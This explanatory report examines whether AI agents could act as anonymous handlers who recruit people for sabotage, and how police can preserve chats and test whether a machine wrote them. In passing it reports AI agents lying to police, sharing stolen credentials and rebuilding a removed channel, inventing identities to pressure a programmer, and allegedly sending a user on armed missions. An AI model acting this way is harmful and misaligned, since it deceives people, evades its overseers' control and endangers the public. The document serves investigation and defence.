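# What an arrested human operative could reveal about an AI handler

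## AI handlers and the arrest of recruits who never met their handler

A handler recruits a person for secret or illegal work, gives the instructions (the "tasking") and pays. Traditionally this was an intelligence officer, often one working under diplomatic cover. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though, police in Europe have arrested many people who never met an officer. These recruits received an offer of money from an account on a messaging app to photograph a building or set fire to one, did it, and sent back a video. An AI system could run an account like that, since the work consists of writing messages, remembering who has done what and releasing payments, all of which AI systems can already do. Police who arrest the recruit, or operative, therefore now have to ask whether the handler was a person or an AI system.

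### From a job offer to a username

On the night of 20 March 2024, three men in their twenties drove to an industrial estate in east London, set fire to a warehouse and filmed the fire. One of the burned units held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that the film went to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old whom the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner had contacted through the messaging app Telegram. According to the British investigation, the three men did not know they were working for Russia.

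Many cases begin with a job offer in a Telegram channel or a private message. A former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence told Sahuquillo that recruiters look for people in personal or social difficulty, and for known criminals. Some offers state the pay. One Telegram network offered $1,500 to $3,000 for burning NATO military equipment, Ukrainian organisations' property or critical infrastructure in the European Union, according to Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026), a Lithuanian report on an investigation by the Polish outlet Vot Tak.

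The first jobs are usually small. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), an independent foundation, keeps a dataset of Russian-linked sabotage with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that handlers pay very little for a simple task, then raise both the fee and the seriousness of the task, in some cases up to arson or explosives. The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* describes Serhiy S., a man desperate for money whose Telegram contact asked for photographs of shopping centres and industrial estates in the Polish city of Wrocław. Once they had agreed on a target, Serhiy was to burn it down for $4,000. A judge sentenced him to eight years in prison, although he never set the fire.

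A handler who is not present wants proof of the work. Recruits in Latvia photographed and filmed possible targets for their organisers, and a set of Russian-backed Telegram channels posing as British far-right groups offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque. In one Lithuanian case, ICCT reports, the network used a separate operative, a Cuban citizen, to assess the damage. Payment follows, often in cryptocurrency. In October, Dumitrescu (2026) reported on Moldovans suspected of sabotage on Russian orders in *Recrutați pe Telegram și plătiți în criptomonede* ("Recruited on Telegram and paid in cryptocurrency"), a headline that would fit many similar stories.

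If police arrest the person who lit the fire, the recruit's phone may hold a chat with a username, some photographs and perhaps a cryptocurrency wallet address. The recruit can describe the instructions the account sent and how they were worded, but not a face. The messaging company's records of the account may be in another country, as may the payment records. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, a specialist in illicit finance, says that money moves quickly, especially through crypto and informal cash services, while legal cooperation across borders is slow.

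A recruit may also be sincerely mistaken about the employer. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty for the same house in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. Anyone who had taken up the offer would have told the police, in good faith, that the client was a racist.

Investigations often appear to stop before they reach the handler. ICCT counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and only one case involved operatives of the Russian security services. The count includes only incidents where someone found enough evidence to implicate Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that attribution there remains hard because the authorities rarely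 identify the perpetrators.

Roughly 90 per cent of the perpetrators in the dataset acted with at least one other person, so one arrest can lead to accomplices and sometimes to a middleman such as Earl. Some Ukrainian refugees were contacted by a handler they had known before the war, and a recruit in that position can give the police a name. Prosecutors occasionally reach people higher up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged With Conspiring To Finance Terrorism* (2026) announced charges against five people accused of working for Russian intelligence to carry out attacks and murders around the world. But where the recruit's only link to the handler was an account, the arrest by itself yields little more than a username.

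### Three explanations for the account

A *human handler* is a person who writes and decides everything without a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The published accounts treat all the cases above as the work of human handlers, and that is still the natural assumption for an investigator to start with.

An *AI-assisted handler* is a person or service that chooses the tasks and uses an AI to write or run the conversation. The AI can do a very large share of the work, and the clearest examples come from computer crime. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. Such campaigns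 no longer require state backing. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a single hacker allegedly used AI agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies, at a cost researchers put at about $5,000. In both cases a person wanted the break-ins, and someone who wanted a warehouse burned could delegate the recruiting to an AI in the same way.

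An *autonomous AI handler* is an AI system that decides for itself what to task a recruit with, without an order from any person. It doesn't need a larger purpose of its own. One scenario in a paper by the legal scholar Joshua Krook, summarised by Help Net Security, is an agent that pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means. The person who gave the agent that goal never asked it to, for example, send a stranger to a warehouse.

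The police need to know whether a person intended the fire, because that person would be a suspect and would probably try again. If nobody intended it, they need to find whoever can switch the system off, and that person may not know about the fire. There is still a reasonable objection to treating these cases as a separate category. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* interviewed about a run of incidents in 2026, thinks that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in the same article that people create agents and set their tasks, so people must answer for them. They may well be right about responsibility, but that is a broader question than the one the police have to answer.

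### What changes if nobody gave the order

Arresting one recruit does not stop a human handler either. A European security official quoted by The Week calls the saboteurs disposable and says Moscow does not care about them. But governments know where to direct a response. They can expel Russian diplomats and indict Russian officers, and they can count on somebody in Moscow to notice.

An autonomous handler may have nobody in that position. After the arrest, the software can simply offer the job to someone else. Its owner, if it has one who is paying attention, may think it is doing something harmless. In a minor case from the summer of 2026, a company did not know for about ten weeks that its own software had lied to the police. During automated testing on 18 July, an Anthropic agent visited a public website for crime tips in Philadelphia and reported a made-up sighting of someone who matched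 the description of a murder suspect. The tip did no damage because the Philadelphia authorities' system had marked it as spam. bdnews24's *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) carried the story from the BBC. *Umetna inteligenca sama kontaktirala policijo in se zlagala o umoru*, a report in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, adds that Anthropic noticed only at the end of September and told the police on 7 October.

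Closing one channel may not be enough, either. Scientific American reports that in the weeks around a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an internal software store as a message board to share stolen credentials and hand out assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents set up another board by a different method and resumed work. Krook argues that punishment has a similar limit, because an operator can copy an agent or restart it under a new account faster than any enforcement action can take effect.

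Existing law does not deal adequately with this case. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, a planner who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime counts as the principal offender. Krook imagines an AI agent that splits a criminal plan into errands, each legal on its own, and hires a different person for each. None of those people has the guilty mind required for a conviction, and no court can try the agent. Of the twenty combinations of actor and scenario Krook examines, nine produce no criminal liability for anyone. PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) covers the wider policy debate, which began in earnest after leading technology companies disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations.

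### Agents, providers and where the evidence sits

PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans. More precisely, an *AI agent* is a language model with tools, a memory and a goal, which can act over many steps without a prompt for each. Its tools determine what it can do. An agent with a messaging account and a means of payment has most of what a remote handler uses.

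The model has to run on somebody's computer, often one belonging to a *provider*, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that runs the model and sells access to it. People typically reach the model through a web page or an app, while software uses an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another company's service. Agents commonly use APIs for other online services too. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its files, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run it. If the handler uses such a model, there may be no provider to ask, and investigators have to find the computer running it.

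This gives investigators two places to look. *Recruit-side evidence* is what the recruit remembers and what their devices and accounts contain, including the chat, the photographs and the payment received. Police have much of it within hours of the arrest. *Upstream evidence* is the records that providers, cloud companies, platforms and payment firms keep about whoever was at the other end. Police generally have to request these, often from abroad. The two kinds of evidence can reveal very different things. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that workers on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, have no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program employs them, while the marketplace's own identifiers record whether a job arrived through the website or through software. That record doesn't prove whether a person or a program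 posted the job, since a person can post through software and a program can operate a web browser.

### The position in December 2026

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. By early December its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles and an API for agents. A customer, or the customer's agent, sets a task, specifies the proof required, picks a person nearby, checks the proof and then releases the money, which the marketplace holds until then. This is nearly the same sequence as in the sabotage cases, except that a legal business acts as the intermediary. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from the end of May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5 per cent required some action in the physical world, and 37.1 per cent asked for a photograph as proof. A request for photographic proof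 is therefore little evidence of whether a job is criminal or who is behind it.

AI agents have also deceived strangers when it helped with a task. In July 2026, without being told to, one agent invented several identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* stresses that this happened in a test with some safety filters switched off.

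An agent can hire people, and an agent has lied to a real person without being told to. Three news searches in early December 2026 found no arrest of a recruit whom an agent had sent, on its own initiative, to commit a crime, though three searches could have missed one. The closest case they found was the false tip in Philadelphia, where the agent hired nobody.

I would not infer much from the lack of reported cases. ICCT notes that many sabotage cases become public only after the investigation ends, which takes time. Also, if police had arrested a recruit tasked by an AI but had traced the handler only to a username, the news report would probably look much like Dumitrescu's, with the suspects, Telegram, the cryptocurrency and a handler everyone assumed was human.

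## Securing what the recruit's phone, accounts and memory hold

A username usually comes with a conversation, and on some apps the handler can erase that conversation from the recruit's phone. 9to5Mac's *Telegram privacy features likely to prove controversial* (2019) reports that Telegram began letting either person in a private chat delete the whole chat or any message in it, including those the other person wrote, from both people's devices at any time. A handler who expected a video of a fire and has heard nothing for an hour has good reason to erase the chat. Officers therefore need to secure the phone before they do much else, and the order of the steps affects how much of the conversation survives.

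### The first hours

Officers usually start by cutting the phone off from every network, using airplane mode or a Faraday bag, which blocks radio signals. A command to delete a chat or wipe the device then can't reach it. They also keep the phone charged and switched on, because an examiner can generally get more data from a phone that has been unlocked since it last started than from one that has just restarted.

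Isolating a seized phone from networks stops a remote wipe, but the phone can still lose data by itself. A message with a timer can expire inside an evidence bag, and some phones restart after a few days without use. Courts often assume that isolation is enough, which Forensic Magazine's *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices* attributes to outdated information. It recommends copying the phone's contents as soon as possible after the seizure, at the scene if officers can. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for forensic examiners, devoted a separate paper to timely copying, *Position on Timely Preservation via Digital Acquisition* (2025). The obstacle is often legal, because jurisdictions differ on whether copying alone counts as a search. Someone should therefore request the necessary authority while the phone is on its way to the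 laboratory.

Copying the phone captures only some of the messages, because apps keep them in different places. Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats" sit on the company's servers without end-to-end encryption, and Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ* explains that a user can log in on any device and see all of them at once. Its "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the people in the conversation can read them. Each person can read them on only one device, and the messages can be set to self-destruct on a timer.

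The handler can still delete a cloud chat from the server after police take the phone offline. The phone keeps its own copy, but this may be incomplete because apps often store only part of a long history on the device. Reconnecting the phone to load the rest will also sync any deletions. It is safer to copy the phone offline first, then log in to the account from a police computer, where the law allows it, and download whatever remains on the server. Police can also ask the company the same day to preserve its records, because the formal request for them may take months. A secret chat leaves no readable copy on a server, so the recruit's phone may be the only source apart from the handler's own device.

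Some of the conversation may no longer exist. Phones generally log a voice call and its length, but they don't record the sound. An expired message sometimes survives in a notification, a screenshot the recruit took, or a copy the recruit forwarded to someone else. Because recruits so often have accomplices, investigators have reason to find out quickly whether there is a second phone.

### Why screenshots are a poor substitute

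Photographing the screen is a quick, sensible precaution when a phone is unlocked and might lock. But a photograph shows only what the app displays, typically a name the handler can change at any time, a clock time without seconds and the current wording of each message.

A structured export contains much more. Telegram's desktop program, for example, can write a file that lists each message's number, the sender's account number, the time to the second, the message being replied to and the time of any edit. In some apps, a gap in the numbering is a sign that a message has disappeared. Analysts need the seconds to measure how quickly the handler replied. To test whether a machine wrote the messages, they need the exact characters, including odd punctuation and stray formatting marks, and a record of which messages somebody edited later.

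The examiner also computes a hash of the export, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. If a defence lawyer later asks whether the police edited the conversation, the examiner can compute the hash again and check whether the two match.

### What else the phone and accounts contain

Police should take *photographs and videos* from the phone's own storage where possible. The original file of a recruit's proof video often records when, where and on what device the recruit filmed it, details that messaging apps commonly strip out when they compress a file for sending. Files sent by the handler are rarer and may tell police more about the handler. If the handler sent a photograph of the target, the person who took it may be another recruit. Police should also preserve the original audio of *voice notes*, because a specialist needs it to look for signs of synthetic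 speech.

*Links and upload addresses* can identify companies besides the messaging app for police to approach, such as the host of a web page or shared folder through which the recruit delivered the video. A separate upload address for each recruit could suggest that software was managing the operation, although ordinary file-sharing services also create separate addresses.

Police should keep the full task description and check whether its details are true. If it mentions a delivery at nine o'clock, they should find out whether there was one. A handler who knew about an unadvertised delivery had a source of information, which police may be able to find. If there was no delivery, the handler may have been a language model, which can produce false details fluently, or a person who was lying or misinformed.

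In some task descriptions, the poster openly claims to be an AI. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reproduces a post from the RentAHuman marketplace in which an agent asked for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. A human could have written that post. Krook says the site's users include people looking for material for jokes, and a criminal might also find it useful to pose as an AI.

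A *job-platform account* is more useful than the wording of the job. Krook points out that a user has to give an agent payment details or a login before it can hire through a platform such as Fiverr or Upwork. That user may not have ordered the crime, but is a person police can look for. Officers should save the recruit's side of the account, including the listing and the messages, before the listing comes down. They should copy any *wallet address* electronically, because one wrong character makes it useless for tracing the payment.

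*AI apps* on the recruit's phone are easy to overlook. The recruit may have used a chatbot to translate the handler's messages or to write the replies. This matters a good deal for later tests, because the recruit may then have produced some of the machine-written text on the phone. The chatbot may also have been the one giving the advice. Forensic software may not recognise a new app's files, and SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Forensic Analysis* includes techniques for analysing such data. The phone may hold only part of the history, so police should also look at the recruit's computer and the account itself.

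### What to ask the recruit

The recruit should tell the whole story without interruption before anybody mentions AI. A frightened suspect who hears an officer wonder aloud whether the handler was a bot may start to remember it that way. Some specific questions help once the account is finished.

*Was there ever a meeting, a dead drop or a live call?* A meeting or a dead drop (a hidden place where one person leaves cash or equipment for another) shows that another person was involved in the operation. That person may not have been the handler, because a handler can hire one recruit to meet another or to leave a package. A recruit who says "I talked to him on the phone" may have been talking to an AI, because chatbots can now hold a spoken conversation.

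The export shows how fast the handler replied, and at what hours, far more accurately than anyone could remember. The recruit can help with what the export lacks, such as the hours of calls or whether the handler ever replied on another app.

*Did the handler forget, repeat or contradict itself?* A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent running a conversation over several weeks may forget an early detail, but so may a tired person with thirty recruits or a colleague who takes over the account in the evening. A good memory is also weak evidence that the handler is human. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that Google made the memory of its chatbot Gemini automatic and persistent in August 2025. The recruit's answer is mainly useful for directing an analyst to particular messages.

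An opinion formed in the interview room is weak evidence of what the recruit thought the handler was, and of when they thought it. A message to a friend three weeks before the arrest, complaining that the new boss "writes like a robot", is stronger evidence because the recruit had no reason at that point to prepare a defence.

Even then, an honest belief is weak evidence, because people are bad at telling a language model from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 36 per cent without those instructions, and 23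 per cent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

A recruit has longer than the five minutes Jones and Bergen's participants had, often weeks, and might notice something they had no time to see. But those participants knew that one of the two they were talking to was a machine, and they were trying to identify it. A recruit who needs the money and has no reason to suspect a machine will probably look less closely. GPT-4.5 is also an old model, and there is little reason to expect its successors to be easier to spot.

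### Two cases where the person knew

If the recruit opened the chatbot, police don't have to rely on the recruit's ability to detect an AI. In two well-documented cases, a man went armed to a real place after long conversations with a commercial AI product. Neither man was a recruit in the usual sense, since nobody hired or paid him, but both cases show how much investigators can learn from a full log.

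On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) dates their exchanges almost day by day. On 5 December Chail told Sarai he was an assassin. On 17 December he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai replied "that's very wise", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from the court.

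The log also contains messages that could have discouraged the attack. On 11 December, Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told police in an interview that he had given himself up because he remembered this. An investigator who had copied only the alarming passages could not have checked his account.

The log shows that Sarai told Chail it was an AI on 18 December, after he suggested that it loved him only because of its programming. Chail's own belief is much harder to establish. He told one psychiatrist that using the app felt like talking to a real person. Another psychiatrist thought Chail had always been able to recognise that he was dealing with an AI. The judge found that by Christmas Chail had become psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

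Later accounts of the case can mislead. Krook places the arrest at Buckingham Palace and says the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. In the published remarks, the opinions about the encouragement come from two of the psychiatrists. One thought Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to it, and the other thought it may have reinforced his intentions.

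The second case is still in dispute. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for everyday tasks such as shopping and planning travel. He died by suicide on 2 October. In March 2026 his father sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California. The complaint alleges that Gemini persuaded Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, then sent him on armed "missions" to free it. Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* quotes the complaint's central claim that Gemini pushed him to stage a "mass casualty attack" near Miami International Airport.

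According to the complaint, Gavalas drove with knives to a storage centre near the airport on 29 September to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as Gemini's body. Chow reports that the instructions included destroying the truck and any witnesses. No truck came, and he went home. According to the suit, Gemini sent him back on 1 October to get a medical mannequin and gave him a door code, which didn't work.

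If the allegations are true, no person chose those tasks, which makes the case a closer match for an autonomous handler than the false crime tip in Philadelphia, even though Gavalas started the conversation and police did not arrest him over the missions. The companies and locations were real, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, but the truck never appeared, so accurate details are not enough to show that a task is genuine. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thinks the real companies and locations helped convince Gavalas. Some of the conversation took place through a voice feature, and Gavalas told Gemini early on that it was "way too real".

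Google says the exchanges were fantasy role play, and that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint says that when Gavalas asked whether this was role play, Gemini told him it was not. Both accounts may be right. To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on the transcripts, describes times when Gemini tried to end the conversation, and several when it reminded him that it was a language model playing a role, after which the story resumed.

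The complaint doesn't include full transcripts, as the Miami Herald notes, so its quotations can't establish how typical the worst messages were. The full log might show this. Gavalas's father found it on his son's computer about two weeks after the death, and it ran to 2,000 printed pages. Google should have its own records to compare with the log, since Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for sensitive content, according to the complaint.

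In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the claims are really about what the chatbot said, and that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability law to ideas and their effect on a listener. Three searches in early December 2026 found no ruling on the motion, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

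### How this step fails

Sometimes the conversation is gone before police can get to it. If the handler deleted a cloud chat before anyone isolated the phone, an examiner may recover fragments from the phone's storage, but often won't. If the messages were end-to-end encrypted, the company may be able to supply account details and connection records, but not the text. Police then have only the recruit's memory and whatever the recruit copied elsewhere, which is too little to seriously test who or what wrote the messages.

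A locked phone causes similar trouble, though perhaps only temporarily. Specialist tools can open some phones, depending on the model and on whether anyone has unlocked it since it was last switched on. British police can obtain a notice requiring a suspect to disclose a passcode, and refusing is a crime. American courts disagree about whether forcing a suspect to disclose one violates the right against self-incrimination. Investigators may also find the same data on a laptop logged in to the same account, in a backup or on an accomplice's phone. However, the handler can delete a cloud chat during the weeks a laboratory spends trying to unlock the phone.

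The recruit may also blame an AI. This may sound less guilty than admitting to being paid by a handler from Moscow, and it protects that handler. But it may help the recruit less than expected. Krook ties a recruit's liability to what the recruit knew, and a person who knowingly sets fire to a warehouse knows what matters for liability, whether a human or an AI sent the address.

Dates are the best check on such a story. Chail was searching for the royal family's Christmas plans in September 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Had he claimed that the chatbot gave him the idea, his own phone and shopping records would have contradicted him. (In fact he said that Sarai and the other "angels" had never told him to kill the Queen and had only encouraged him.)

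His journal shows that a recruit's own documents may be unreliable. He kept it as a draft email, nobody knows exactly when he wrote each entry, and in one of them he said he would remove the parts where he was lying. The judge accepted that he may have rewritten entries to fit a story. A recruit could alter or invent a chat with an AI in the same way. If the recruit names a commercial chatbot and an account, police can ask the company whether the conversation took place. If the recruit says only that the stranger on Telegram must have been a machine, police have no such company to ask and must start with the messages themselves.

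## Testing whether a machine wrote the messages

An analyst with a clean export of the chat can run three kinds of test on it. A *detector* estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text. An *attribution classifier* names the AI model whose writing the text most resembles. A *watermark check* looks for a hidden statistical pattern that some providers add to their models' text. All three work far better on a page of prose than on a message like "ok, send video when finished", and many of a handler's messages are likely to be that short.

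The test should include only the handler's own messages. The longest ones, such as the original job offer or a full task description, are usually the most useful.

### Detectors on long and short text

A statistical detector runs a text through a language model and measures how predictable each word is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Binoculars, one published method, compares measurements from two models. It needs no training examples, but someone has to choose the score at which a text counts as machine-written. A trained detector is a neural network that has learned to distinguish human from machine writing using a large collection of texts of known origin. Those texts should ideally match the language and style of the messages under investigation.

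The best commercial detectors make very few mistakes on long English passages. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on counterparts written by four AI models. Pangram, a trained detector, wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 per cent of the machine-written ones. An older open-source detector flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of the human passages, depending on the genre. These results somewhat overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test.

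In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on newer models, using the detectors' default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words, and missed almost nothing that the models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the three detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent. An AI handler would probably also have instructions to imitate a particular person.

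*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) shows why short texts are much harder to test. Many statistical detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 words of English.) Suppose only 1 per cent of human texts exceed the threshold at 200 tokens, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the human average, and about 12 per cent of human texts exceed it.

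Real detectors can do worse than that. Binoculars, with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of human texts at 200 tokens, flagged 29 per cent at 10 tokens. When Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold for each length, false alarms stayed at about 5 per cent, but Binoculars caught only 11 per cent of the machine-written texts at 10 tokens and 59 per cent at 200. They recommend that the software report "not enough text" when a passage is too short for a useful answer.

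Commercial detectors perform better. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5 per cent of human texts in any genre. GPTZero flagged at most about 3 per cent of human texts, but it missed 10 to 17 per cent of the reviews and blog posts written by Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

Tweets are closer to chat messages than restaurant reviews are, because reviews are tidier. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) studied 505,159 machine-written tweets on eleven controversial topics. GPTZero was right 94.5 per cent of the time when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for a tweet on a topic. After they trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, no better than chance. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After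 ChatGPT* (2026), which looked at forum posts, the detector also did not reliably detect machine-written comments, and many posts were too short to score.

The analyst can join the handler's messages into one long text to give the detector more to work with. But none of these studies tested joined chat messages, so their error rates don't carry over. The analyst should also run the detector on joined chats in the same language that people certainly wrote, and see how often it flags them. Police forces probably have suitable chat logs from criminal cases before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

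### Other languages and edited text

A recruit in Poland, Latvia or Moldova probably doesn't message the handler in English. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, describes most existing detectors as almost unusable outside English. Detectors trained on Central European languages did best in its tests.

Detectors trained on English can fail badly on other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five widely downloaded English-trained detectors on machine-written Kazakh passages and on human ones published before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged 81 per cent of the human passages but only 52 per cent of those written by the main set of models. Another flagged no text at all, human or machine-written. Ozaman then trained a detector on Kazakh and set its threshold on Kazakh writing. On 50-word extracts, it flagged 1 per cent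 of human texts and caught about two thirds of the machine-written ones, but it caught fewer than half of the full-length passages by KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan.

Editing a text can also change its score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions corrected by professional editors. Across 13 detectors, the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts wrongly labelled machine-written) ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The corrections raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others.

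Even the wording of the instructions to the model can affect the result. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had the same models write Russian texts on the same tasks, with differently worded instructions. The change in wording moved the scores from three methods in one direction and those from a fourth in the other. In another check, removing the marks for bold or italic type changed the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human", although every word stayed the same. An analyst who cleans up the export before testing it may therefore change the result, and should at least record each step.

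### Readers and giveaways

People who regularly write with AI can be very good at recognising machine-written articles, although Jones and Bergen's participants were poor at spotting a machine in a five-minute chat. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave 300 English articles to five people who often wrote or edited with AI models. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. In a smaller batch, four people with little such experience caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones. They were nearly as confident as the experienced group.

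However, I would not rely on one expert. One of the five caught only 17 per cent of the articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none after a further rewrite to make them sound human. Another wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the human articles in one batch as machine-written. Several readers who know the language well and work separately would be safer. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators working across nine languages averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy, and cultural nuance was one of the differences between human and machine writing.

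The experts in Russell and colleagues' study looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words such as "crucial" and "testament". A message such as "gate is on the left, 40 seconds of video" has none of these. Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people to judge tweets, which are closer in length to such a message. Their accuracy was 61 per cent for ordinary GPT-4o and 54 per cent for the version with further training.

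Sometimes no test is necessary because the messages contain obvious signs of a chatbot. A message may include stray asterisks or hash marks, which chatbots use to format text. The account may suddenly refuse to help with anything illegal, then resume discussing the job a minute later. It may also send part of its own instructions, such as a placeholder for the recruit's name or a reminder to keep replies under forty words. Leaked instructions are the most valuable of these signs because they may show what somebody asked the model to do, although another AI agent could have written them.

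Such mistakes are uncommon, and their absence proves very little. Ozaman filtered refusals and repeated instructions out of the models' Kazakh text and removed 60 outputs in which a single word mixed two alphabets, leaving nearly 5,600 passages. Anyone running an AI handler could filter its messages too, and a person copying text from a chatbot would normally delete an apology at the top. A human handler can also fake such a mistake.

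### Naming the model

If a machine did write the messages, police will want to know which company to approach. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent after another model had reworded or translated the responses. Some of the differences are easy to see, such as how much formatting a model uses and whether it tends to open with "Certainly!" Others are in how often it uses ordinary words.

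The result is impressive, but identifying the model would be much harder in a criminal investigation. The classifier had to choose one of five models, so it would have attributed a text by a human or a sixth model to one of those five. It was also less accurate with closely related models. It correctly identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a text 59.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. According to *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), existing attribution methods often lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text and on later versions of a model. Companies release new versions every few months, so a classifier built a few months before an arrest may already be out of date.

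An investigator might paste a message into a large language model and ask whether a machine wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests how well such models identify the author of a single text, whether human or AI. Some scored 100 per cent on the easier tasks, but several scored zero on the hardest.

Developers also sometimes train one model on the output of another, and Sun and colleagues found that many of the distinctive patterns carry over. A message that looks like the work of one company's chatbot may come from an open-weight model trained on that chatbot's answers and running on a private computer, in which case the company would have no record of it. Police can reasonably use attribution to decide whom to ask first, provided they treat the result as a lead.

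### Watermarks

A watermark could in principle give a much firmer answer. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes the best-known design, in which the provider's software favours certain tokens as the model writes. In a simple version, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each token, then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one of the halves. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can reconstruct each split and count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

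A person who doesn't know the key will choose tokens from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. A human text of 200 tokens should therefore contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. If 130 are favoured, the text is z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score that high by chance, so this is strong evidence that a machine wrote it.

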